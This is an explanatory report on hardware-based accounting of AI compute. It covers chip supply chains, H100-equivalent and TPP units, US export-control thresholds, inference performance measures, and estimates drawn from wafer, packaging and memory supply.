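# Hardware-based accounting of AI compute, from chip factories to electrical power

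## What compute accounting is and what it counts

Compute accounting means estimating how much AI computing capacity exists, where it is and how much of it is in use, and checking that the separate estimates agree. "Compute" means computing power. For AI, it comes mostly from accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips, which are specialized for the arithmetic that AI models require. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "compute accounting" more narrowly, for checking that the declared uses of a data center add up to the work its chips could have done.

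Few companies publish how much compute they have. Among the leading AI developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported this capacity as electrical power, which was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), converted the last figure into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that expresses every chip as a multiple or fraction of Nvidia's H100. For the other developers, it also drew on financial filings, analysts' figures and its own study of data centers. A country's compute is even harder to estimate. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated China's supply at about 2.8 million H100e, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

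Some governments have required developers to report their compute. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Checking these figures from outside has to start with physical evidence.

### From wafer to power supply

Nvidia designs the chip for an accelerator and sends the design to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC patterns many copies of the processor onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. It then cuts the wafer into separate processors, called dies. The share of dies that pass testing is the yield. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of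 fast memory that sit right beside the processor. TSMC joins the die and memory into one package using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS. Adding a circuit board and final assembly completes the accelerator. In its accounts of component costs, Epoch AI counts everything up to this point as part of the accelerator, and counts switches, host processors, cooling and buildings as part of the data center.

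A server maker then puts several accelerators into one machine. Nvidia's server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts. The H100s account for 5.6 kilowatts of that, at 700 watts each, and the rest goes to ordinary processors, fans and other parts. An operator stacks the servers in racks, links them with fast networking and houses them in a data center with its own cooling and electrical substation. According to a rule of thumb in Epoch AI's public database *AI Chip Sales*, the whole facility draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it.

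Compute can be counted at four stages on this path, called layers: fabrication, accelerators, data centers and electrical power. The evidence for fabrication is records of wafers, packaging capacity and memory; for accelerators, it is sales figures; for data centers, satellite images; and for power, meters and transmission lines.

The same chips pass through all four layers, so a number from one layer limits what the numbers from the others can be. Amazon does not publish the total number of Trainium2 accelerators it has installed. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) starts with two data center campuses that together held about 1.3 million, so the total is at least that high. Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict production of 1.1 to 1.4 million in 2025. That forecast now looks low, but it makes a total several times larger than the count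 at the two campuses unlikely. The document estimates a total of 2 to 3 million.

### Why governance proposals start from hardware

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, and people to put them together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for governing compute. It argues that compute has four useful properties: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

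Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it. A chip busy with one user's work also has less capacity for another's. By contrast, anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

The clusters that train leading models are detectable because they are so large. They contain tens of thousands of accelerators, draw tens of megawatts and fill buildings the size of several football fields. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run there or whether the work is AI at all. Spreading training over many small sites would make detection harder still. The argument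 is strong for the largest clusters but applies much less to a few dozen chips.

Sastry and colleagues call compute quantifiable, meaning that chips can be counted and have published specifications. Research talent, by contrast, has no unit of measurement. A chip's specification gives its peak rate, however, and real workloads fall short of that rate by varying amounts.

Concentration has changed the most since 2024. Sastry and colleagues cited figures showing that TSMC had about 90% of contract chipmaking at the most advanced sizes in 2020 and that Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data center GPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), which also counts the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, puts Nvidia at about half of units sold and just over 66% of computing capacity by late 2025. Fabrication has spread much less. Nearly the whole supply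 still passes through TSMC, and the main exception is Huawei, whose separate manufacturing chain produced roughly 6% of chips in 2025. A count at TSMC would therefore still cover most of the world's new compute, but it would miss much of what China makes for itself, which many of the people counting most want to know. Ansari argues that the period in which concentration makes hardware controls workable is ending.

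Even an exact count of hardware measures the resources for building AI systems, and only indirectly what those systems can do. Algorithms improve, so a fixed amount of compute yields a more capable model each year.

### Production, capacity and use

People often treat three quantities as one. Production is the number of chips made in a period, such as a quarter. Installed capacity is the peak computing rate of the accelerators in place on a given date, whether or not they are running. Use is the number of operations the chips perform over a period.

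Production and the total stock of compute grow at different speeds. According to Epoch AI, production, measured as the capacity added each quarter, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the world's stock of compute tripled during 2025, and that 2.7 times as much was installed that year as in 2024. Together, these figures imply that two thirds of the compute in existence at the end of 2025 was installed that year, and less than a tenth before 2024. An estimate of the total will therefore be wrong if its data for the latest few quarters are wrong, even if its older data are good.

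Use adds time to the calculation:

**operations performed = peak rate × running time × utilization**

The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. An H100 chip has a peak rate of 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit FLOPs per second, and utilization is the share of the peak rate that a workload achieves. At 50% utilization, a training run of 10^24 FLOPs would take a thousand H100s about twelve days and sixteen H100s about two years. Capacity therefore only limits how much work can be done by a certain date. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the US policy institute IAPS, reports an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to larger numbers of chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer training runs, which no count of hardware would show.

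A company or country can have more than one correct compute total, depending on whether the count covers chips it owns, chips it can use, or chips on its soil. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, while five large US technology companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. ChinaTalk's total for China includes chips abroad that Chinese companies can reach over the internet, which a count of chips on Chinese soil would leave out.

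### The basic balance

Production and capacity are connected by simple bookkeeping:

**installed capacity = (chips made − inventory − losses − retirements) × performance per chip**

"Chips made" is the cumulative total up to a given date. Inventory is finished chips not yet installed, losses are chips that broke or disappeared, and retirements are chips their owners have taken out of service. The sum is done separately for each chip model, and the results are added. For a single country, "chips made" means domestic production plus imports, legal or smuggled, minus exports.

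Suppose a country has obtained 1,000,000 chips, of which 150,000 are in warehouses, 20,000 have failed and 30,000 are retired. That leaves 800,000 installed chips. If each is 0.8 times as fast as an H100, the country's installed capacity is 640,000 H100e.

Retirements subtract little from the total while the stock grows this fast. The growth figures above imply that if owners had scrapped every accelerator installed before 2024, the world total at the end of 2025 would have been only about 9% lower. Inventory, meaning chips delivered but not yet switched on, matters more. If the stock triples in a year and chips are switched on three months after delivery, about 24% of all delivered capacity is idle at any moment. Such delays occur when a site has no power for its chips and they wait in warehouses. Epoch AI's sales database counts chips once they are delivered and ready to install, and does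 not explicitly subtract retirements, so its totals are better read as compute delivered than as compute running.

### How wrong an estimate can be

To compare estimates made by different methods it helps to have one measure of their spread. The uncertainty factor is the upper end of an estimate's range divided by its lower end. If a range runs from 1 million to 2 million H100e, the factor is 2, and a central estimate of 1.4 million could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.4. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that five developers used in December 2025 show how much the factor can vary within one project:

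| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 |

The factors for Google DeepMind and Meta are the largest because outsiders cannot see how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab and everything else.

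All five ranges are 90% intervals, meaning the estimator thinks there is a one in ten chance that the true value lies outside. Many published ranges have no stated probability. You and colleagues, for example, call the 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips above a plausible range. Other ranges simply run from the lowest analyst's estimate to the highest. For Huawei's output in 2025, the US Commerce Department gave 200,000 Ascend chips and the research firm SemiAnalysis gave about 805,000, a factor of 4, though the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. You and colleagues put most weight on SemiAnalysis, and the top of their own 90% interval for the computing power of those chips is only 1.4 times the bottom. The factor of 4 measures disagreement between sources and the factor of 1.4 measures one team's uncertainty, so comparing ranges requires knowing how each was produced.

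### Who needs the figures, and how exact they must be

Officials who run export controls want to know how much compute a rival has and how much of it arrived despite the rules. Epoch AI estimated with 90% confidence that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. This range, with an uncertainty factor of 5.5, is too wide to judge the policy by, because smuggling supplied about a fifth of China's compute at the low end and more than half at the high end. A factor of 2 around the median would be enough to show that smuggled chips were a minority. Refining the estimate of the world total won't provide that precision, because the median is only 3% of the total.

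Domestic oversight usually concerns one developer and one model, so what matters is how much compute is used. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) include a hardware-based way of estimating that number, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports a permitted error of 30%. If that means 30% in either direction, the uncertainty factor is about 1.9. A developer can stay within this margin because it knows which chips it ran and for how long. An outsider working from satellite images would struggle to do so, though a much rougher estimate would be enough for a model far above or below the threshold.

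An international agreement would require the most extensive compute accounting. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations and on any cluster larger than 16 H100e outside monitored sites. They expect satellites to detect data centers with more than 10,000 H100s, but 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts. To find smaller clusters, they add sales records, mandatory reporting, inspections and whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds inspectors in chip factories and documents that track each component through the supply chain.

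Such an agreement needs a complete count. If the world's stock is about 20 million H100e, as Epoch AI's figures imply, a count that is 99% complete still misses 200,000. Gathered in one place and running at half their peak rate, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in under an hour and a half. Baker and colleagues set the coarser target of detecting the use of thousands of chips for several months, and divide it into two tasks: accounting for the work of known data centers, and establishing that no hidden ones exist. Meters and logs can help with known sites, while evidence of hidden ones has to come from chips that were made but cannot be located.

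## Choosing a unit for chips of different kinds

Adding up chips of different models requires a common unit. Nvidia's B200 performs about seventeen times as many 8-bit operations per second as its H20, but each appears as one chip in a shipping record. Estimators therefore weight every chip by the speed on its maker's specification sheet. Most researchers use H100 equivalents (H100e), while US export officials use total processing performance (TPP).

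### From specification sheet to H100e and TPP

The H100e total for a group of identical chips is:

**H100e = number of chips × peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)**

"Dense" means the chip processes every number in a matrix, zeros included. The 8-bit figure can refer to integers (INT8) or numbers with a fractional part (FP8). Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it understands that the major labs now train at that precision and developers widely use it to run models.

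TPP belongs to a single chip:

**TPP = peak dense operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers**

An exporter calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) for each number format the chip supports and takes the highest result. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the format's bit length, which puts the formats on one scale. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second or half as many 16-bit ones, and both give a TPP of 15,832.

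The H20 is rated at 296 trillion operations per second. Dividing that by the H100's 1,979 trillion gives 0.15 H100e, and multiplying 296 by 8 gives a TPP of 2,368. Huawei's Ascend 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so the conversion must use its integer rating instead. ChinaTalk converts 650,000 of these chips into 499,000 H100e, which implies that each chip performs about 1,520 trillion operations per second.

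| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | H100e | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| B200 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 40,000 | 8.0 |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,520 | 0.77 | about 12,200 | 3.2 |

Even a correct reading of the spec sheet can give more than one value for the same chip. Nvidia rates the B200 at 5,000 trillion operations per second in its GB200 systems but at 4,500 in its standard eight-GPU server, where it is worth 2.3 H100e.

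H100e and TPP normally give the same ratios between chips, because halving the bit length usually doubles the speed. The B300 is an exception. Nvidia raised its 4-bit rate to 15,000 trillion operations per second but left its 8-bit rate the same as the B200's, so a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s in H100e but 3.8 in TPP. The difference affects comparisons with China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's Ascend 950 at half an H100 and a seventh of a B300, which makes a B300 worth 3.5 H100s. That figure is hard to derive from 8-bit ratings and probably reflects 4-bit arithmetic. On 8-bit ratings alone, a B300 is worth closer to five Ascend 950s than seven.

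### Misreadings that double a total

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice the figure in the H100e formula. The higher number assumes sparsity. If two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero, the chip can skip them, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as done. Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves such ratings because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most leading training runs do not use sparsity. Using sparse ratings for every Nvidia chip, including the H100, would not change the H100e total for an all-Nvidia fleet, but it would halve the H100e count of every chip whose maker quotes only dense figures.

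Leaving out the bit length causes the same error. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) at the end of 2025. That is about 800,000 H100e if the operations are 8-bit, or 1.6 million if they are 16-bit.

Headline ratings for new chips often combine sparsity with a short bit length. NVIDIA advertises its Rubin GPU at up to 50 petaflops, a figure for sparse 4-bit arithmetic. Halving it once for sparsity and once for bit length gives about 6 H100e, compared with 25 if the headline figure is used unadjusted. This conversion is a rule of thumb, since ratings do not always differ by exactly a factor of two between formats. The chip's own dense 8-bit rating should replace it wherever there is one.

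Mistakes also arise over what counts as one chip. The Rubin and B200 GPUs each contain two large processor dies in a single package. A source that counts dies will report twice as many "GPUs" as one that counts packages, and multiplying its figure by the rating of a whole package gives double the correct total.

Nvidia's product names can also make chips easy to miscount. A GB200 "superchip" is a board with two B200 GPUs and a CPU, and a GB200 NVL72 server holds 36 of these boards, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that when industry sources write "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200s, which equal 125,000 H100e. Reading the phrase as 50,000 superchips would double the count to 250,000 H100e.

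These errors multiply. *AI Hardware* lists the B200's headline rating as 20 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, a figure that assumes sparsity. A GB200 superchip has two B200s, so its rating is 40. An estimator who divided 40 petaflops by the H100's dense 8-bit rate and treated the result as the figure for one GPU would count 20 H100e instead of 2.5.

### What US export rules measure

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes the export rules, has changed its definition of a restricted chip several times, and Nvidia has designed new chips to fall outside it.

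The October 2022 rule restricted chips that both scored 4,800 or more on the measure now called TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then cut the link to 400 gigabytes per second without changing the chip's arithmetic performance, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 in the same way from the H100, whose link runs at 900 gigabytes per second. Both chips were barely weaker than the originals, which ChinaTalk blames on poor design of the controls. The H100e unit leaves out communication between chips, so each chip has the same H100e value as its original, and an H800 counts as exactly 1.

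In October 2023 the agency dropped the interconnect test. A TPP of 4,800 was now enough by itself to restrict a data center chip, whatever its links. The agency also added a second measure:

**performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor dies in square millimeters**

Without the density threshold, a maker could have split a powerful design into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and a buyer could have wired them together. The rule therefore restricts chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density is 5.92 or more. A lower tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

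The H20 fits just under these limits. Nvidia started with the H100's 814-square-millimeter die and disabled much of its arithmetic hardware. The H20's TPP is 2,368, below the 2,400 limit. Because the die is so large, its performance density is 2.9, below the 3.2 limit that applies at that TPP. The H100's density is about 19. Neither test covered memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than the H100 has.

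The agency later added memory to the rules. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory sold separately, measured by bandwidth per square millimeter. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license, and Nvidia's regulatory filing described the new limit as covering any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. A January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits, at 15,832 and 4,800, and the B200 meets neither.

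The thresholds are also useful for checking other people's conversions. A TPP of 4,800 equals 0.30 H100e, so no data center chip that a US company sold to China without a license under the October 2023 rule should exceed that. ChinaTalk counts 32,500 of AMD's MI308X, which it calls AMD's equivalent of the H20, as 21,523 H100e. That is 0.66 each, or a TPP of about 10,500, so the conversion is almost certainly too high, but the chips are so few that the error hardly affects the national total.

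### The H20 as a test of the unit

ChinaTalk concedes that the H20 reveals a weakness in H100e. The chip counts as 0.15 H100e but is "arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving inference" (running a finished model). A simple calculation shows when this claim holds.

A model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. Suppose each parameter takes up one byte. The chip then performs two operations on it, a multiplication and an addition, for every request it is serving. With *b* requests in a batch, it performs 2*b* operations for each byte it reads. Reading and arithmetic overlap, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

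**time per token = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak rate)**

An H100 can perform about 591 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an H20 can perform 74. Memory speed therefore limits the H20 in batches smaller than 37 requests and the H100 in batches smaller than about 295. Below 37 requests, the H20 is 1.2 times as fast as the H100 because its memory is faster. The two chips are equally fast at 44 requests. From 295 requests upward, both run at their full arithmetic rate, and the H20 falls to 15% of the H100's speed.

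In real services, long conversations also favor the H20. Each request has its own cache of intermediate results from the text so far, and the chip rereads that cache for every token it generates. Requests in a batch share the parameters but not their caches, so memory speed still limits the chip in long conversations, even when the batch is large. In training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens each time it reads the parameters, so arithmetic is the limit. The same is true of prefill, the stage at which a model takes in a prompt before it answers.

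An H20 is equivalent to 0.15 H100s for training and up to 1.2 H100s for some kinds of inference. These values differ by a factor of up to 8, so no single conversion rate can be right for both uses.

### Epoch AI's index for inference

Some researchers want a separate unit for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. According to a summary on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks over many steps. Each request has 262,000 tokens of context already cached and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on the chip's arithmetic, the size and bandwidth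 of its memory, its links to other chips and its support for low-precision numbers.

On this index, a GB300, the version of the B300 in Nvidia's rack-scale systems, counts as eight H200s, compared with about 2.5 on 8-bit ratings. The index figure is higher partly because the GB300 has about twice the memory of an H200, so more of those very long caches fit on each chip.

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all the AI chips sold to date. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, total capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, accounts for most of the difference. By mid-2026 it supplied 73% of the inference capacity with 50% of the compute, so each H100e of Blackwell chips provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity as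 an H100e of other chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU supplied about another 14% of the inference capacity.

Epoch AI expects the growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much inference capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. The next generation also brings a smaller gain, as Nvidia's Rubin-based VR200 scores 2.2 times as high as a GB300 on the index.

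The narrow 90% range covers uncertainty about shipments and the mix of hardware, but not about the model behind the index, which ignores the maturity of the software and the efficiency of particular AI models. When Epoch AI compared the index with real throughput on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a GB300 reached about half the predicted figure. This was one check on one chip, so it is unclear whether other chips fall short by as much. If they all do, comparisons between chips still hold. If only the newest ones do, the GB300's advantage over the H200 shrinks from eightfold to fourfold, and much of the extra growth disappears.

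The choice of workload matters too. NVIDIA reports up to 20 times as many simultaneous agents per megawatt on a GB300 system as on H200s, on a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. A GB300 draws more power than an H200, so the advantage per chip would be larger. This figure is a vendor's best case for one model at one required speed, and the benchmark's requests average about 27,000 tokens, while Epoch AI's have 262,000. Still, the gap between 8 and more than 20 suggests that an inference unit will be less stable than H100e.

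### Rated and achieved performance of Huawei chips

Poor design or immature software can keep a chip far below its rated speed. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* goes further and argues that operations on different accelerators are different units of work. Its example is the RNGD chip from the Korean company FuriosaAI, which is built around a more general calculation than the matrix multiplication of GPUs and does more computation for each piece of data it fetches. This difference seems to affect achieved speed rather than the unit of work, since fetching less data helps a chip get closer to its peak but doesn't change what counts as a multiplication.

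ChinaTalk treats the ratings of Huawei's chips as doubtful because independent testers have not yet benchmarked the hardware and software together. The most detailed figures so far suggest that H100e understates Chinese compute, at least for inference on Huawei's newest chip, rather than overstating it as one might fear.

They come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that serves its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* gives the chip's dense 8-bit rating as 1,034 trillion operations per second, or 0.52 H100e, and says this is 17% of a GB200's. It is 21% of the 5,000 trillion for one B200. The article lists the GB200's memory bandwidth as 8 terabytes per second, so the name evidently refers to one GPU and not the two-GPU superchip. The Ascend has half that bandwidth, 4 terabytes per second.

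| Ascend 950DT against one Blackwell GPU | Share |
|---|---|
| Rated dense 8-bit arithmetic | 21% |
| Memory bandwidth | 50% |
| Reading prompts (26,030 against 77,740 tokens per second) | 33% |
| Generating text at equal responsiveness | about 30% |
| Revenue per hour | 37% |

On each measure of achieved performance, the Ascend does 1.4 to 1.8 times better than expected from its arithmetic rating. Faster memory can explain some of this difference for generating text. It explains less for reading prompts, where arithmetic should be the limit. The more likely reason there is that DeepSeek gets a smaller share of peak performance from its Nvidia chips.

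Software made much of the difference. DeepSeek raised text generation from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second per card by rewriting its code and spreading the model over 64 cards instead of 32. The chip's rating did not change, but an outsider who measured its speed before those changes would have found little more than a third of the later figure.

All of these numbers come from DeepSeek. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, repeats the company's figure of 118 yuan ($17.60) in revenue per card per hour and quotes analysts who praise the result, but it cites no independent test. DeepSeek has since published the code, so others can try to reproduce the result. The result concerns one model, which DeepSeek adapted to this hardware, and does not apply to training or to the older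 910B and 910C, which make up most of the Ascends in ChinaTalk's count.

### How much the choice of unit adds

For training, the choice of unit adds little uncertainty, because arithmetic is the main limit and H100e measures arithmetic. The B200's two ratings create an uncertainty factor of only about 1.1 for a US fleet. Rated speeds give the same small uncertainty for a Chinese fleet, but nobody outside Huawei and its customers knows what share of the rated speed Huawei's chips reach in a large training run.

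Memory bandwidth is a reasonable alternative to arithmetic for inference, and how much it changes a fleet's total depends on the chips in the fleet. If a US fleet gets half its H100e from Blackwell chips, as the world's stock did in mid-2026, and half from H100s, its total falls by about 2% when counted by memory bandwidth, with the H100 again as the unit. If the older half consists of H200s, which have faster memory, the total rises by 19%. The uncertainty factor between these two units is therefore at most 1.2, but Epoch AI's index widens it. On that index, Blackwell's advantage over the average non-Blackwell chip makes the fleet about 1.9 times as large as its H100e total.

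By ChinaTalk's counts, China's legally bought Nvidia chips and its Huawei Ascend 910s total 1.14 million H100e. Measured by memory bandwidth, the same chips equal 3.0 million H100s, or 2.6 times as many, and about 1.5 million H20s account for most of the increase. Including smuggled chips lowers the ratio to about 2.2, because they are mostly H100s, H200s and B200s, whose ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic performance is closer to the H100's.

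## Counting at the chip factory: wafers, packaging and memory

An accelerator uses part of a logic wafer, part of a packaging wafer and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Anyone who knows how much of each input the factories produced, and how much one accelerator needs, can estimate how many accelerators the factories could have made. This method also includes accelerators that a company has built but not sold, which sales records leave out.

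Epoch AI's AI Chip Components dataset is the most detailed public model of these inputs and covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon for every quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI adds the chips each company sold to those the company built and kept, calculates the components needed to make them, and compares the result with world supply. If sales are unknown, an estimator can use the same formulas in reverse to calculate the number of chips from the components.

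### The formulas

**logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)**

**packaging wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)**

**HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield**

Packaging yield appears in all three formulas because a failed package wastes the processor dies and memory in it. For a chip with two dies, "dies per wafer" means pairs of dies per wafer.

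A wafer is 300 millimeters across, and about 3 millimeters at the edge are unusable, which leaves room for roughly 60 dies the size of an H100's. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use two dies of about that size, so one wafer holds at most 30 pairs. Epoch AI puts die yields on advanced processes at 50 to 85%, with larger dies at the lower end because each is more likely to contain a defect.

Packaging wafers are counted in interposers, the thin layers of silicon wiring that sit under the dies and memory. A Blackwell interposer carries two dies of up to 26 by 33 millimeters and eight memory stacks of 11 by 11 millimeters. Together they fill a rectangle of about 52 by 55 millimeters, so about 16 interposers fit on a wafer. An H100 or H200, from the older Hopper generation, has one die and six memory positions, so about 30 fit. TSMC uses a mature version of CoWoS for Hopper, and Epoch AI estimates its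 yield at 95 to 99%. Blackwell needs a newer, more complex version with a lower yield.

### A worked example for 2025

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but industry analysts put it at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. Epoch AI assumes steady growth in between. The midpoints of the two ranges, 37,500 and 70,000, average 53,750 wafers a month, or 645,000 for 2025. The low ends give 600,000 and the high ends give 690,000.

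Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 58.5% of this capacity, or about 377,000 wafers. If all of them had carried Blackwell chips, they would have had room for 6.0 million packages. TSMC publishes no yield for Blackwell packaging, so the table uses 85% and 95% as illustrative low and high values.

| CoWoS wafers in 2025 | Nvidia packages at 85% yield | Nvidia packages at 95% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 4.8 million | 5.3 million |
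| 645,000 | 5.1 million | 5.7 million |
| 690,000 | 5.5 million | 6.1 million |

The mix of products can affect the chip count more than the yield does. Nvidia was still making Hopper chips in 2025, and a wafer produces about twice as many Hoppers as Blackwells. If a fifth of Nvidia's wafers had carried Hoppers, the central estimate would rise from 5.4 million chips (at 90% yield) to 6.5 million. The effect on total computing power is smaller, because a Blackwell wafer produces about 36 H100e and a wafer of H100s or H200s about 29. The H20 is the exception, because it takes up as much packaging as an H100 but counts as only 0.15 H100e, so a wafer of H20s adds little more than 4 H100e.

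These totals are well above the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2025. Much of the difference consists of chips that were still unfinished or unsold when the year ended.

The other two formulas give compatible results. At a die yield of 70% and a packaging yield of 90%, 5.4 million Blackwell chips require about 287,000 logic wafers. At $15 per gigabyte, they require $17 billion of HBM if all are B200s, with 192 gigabytes each, or $26 billion if all are B300s, with 288 gigabytes each. Epoch AI attributes about 283,000 wafers and $24.3 billion of HBM to Nvidia. This agreement shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but it does not confirm the number of chips, because Epoch AI derived Nvidia's shares of wafers, packaging and HBM from the same sales estimates.

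Outside estimates of packaging use are a better check, and most of them are close to Epoch AI's. For Nvidia in 2024, JP Morgan estimated 192,000 wafers and Epoch AI 187,000. For AMD in 2025, JP Morgan estimated 52,000 and Epoch AI 55,000. The estimates for Google's chips differ more. For 2025, Epoch AI and Global Semi Research both estimate about 80,000 wafers, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000. For 2024, JP Morgan estimates 70,000 and Epoch AI 51,000. JP Morgan counts by supplier and lists Google's chips under Broadcom, which helps build them, so its totals may include chips for other Broadcom customers such as Meta.

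### Estimating the supply of wafers and memory

TSMC reports how much revenue it earns from each generation of its manufacturing process, and dividing that revenue by the price per wafer gives the number of wafers. In the fourth quarter of 2025 it earned $8.01 billion from its 3-nanometer process, which is about 400,000 wafers at $20,000 each. Epoch AI assumes TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity at this level, which makes the world total about 445,000. The same calculation for 3- and 5-nanometer wafers together gives 3.8 million for all of 2025.

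Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafer volume are higher than SemiAnalysis's in every quarter of 2025, by between 4 and 13%, and 8% higher for the year. Epoch AI suspects that its price assumption explains the gap. It uses $20,000 per wafer throughout, although the average price changes with the mix of customers and process versions. If the true average were higher, the same revenue would correspond to fewer wafers. Epoch AI gives a price range of $17,000 to $22,000. Using $22,000 would remove the gap for the year as a whole, but not quite remove the larger gaps in the first and third quarters.

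The memory maker Micron put the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. To get quarterly figures, Epoch AI divides one manufacturer's HBM revenue by that manufacturer's estimated market share.

The HBM market total is among the firmest numbers in the model, but converting it from dollars into a firm chip count requires knowing memory prices and the product mix. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that HBM generally costs $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the same spending could have bought twice as much memory at the lowest price as at the highest. The amount of memory per chip also varies, from 80 gigabytes on an H100 to 288 on a B300.

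### Why packaging and memory limit the count and logic does not

In 2025 the four US AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only about 10% of its advanced logic wafers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use most of the other wafers. Apple probably takes more 3-nanometer wafers than all four designers combined.

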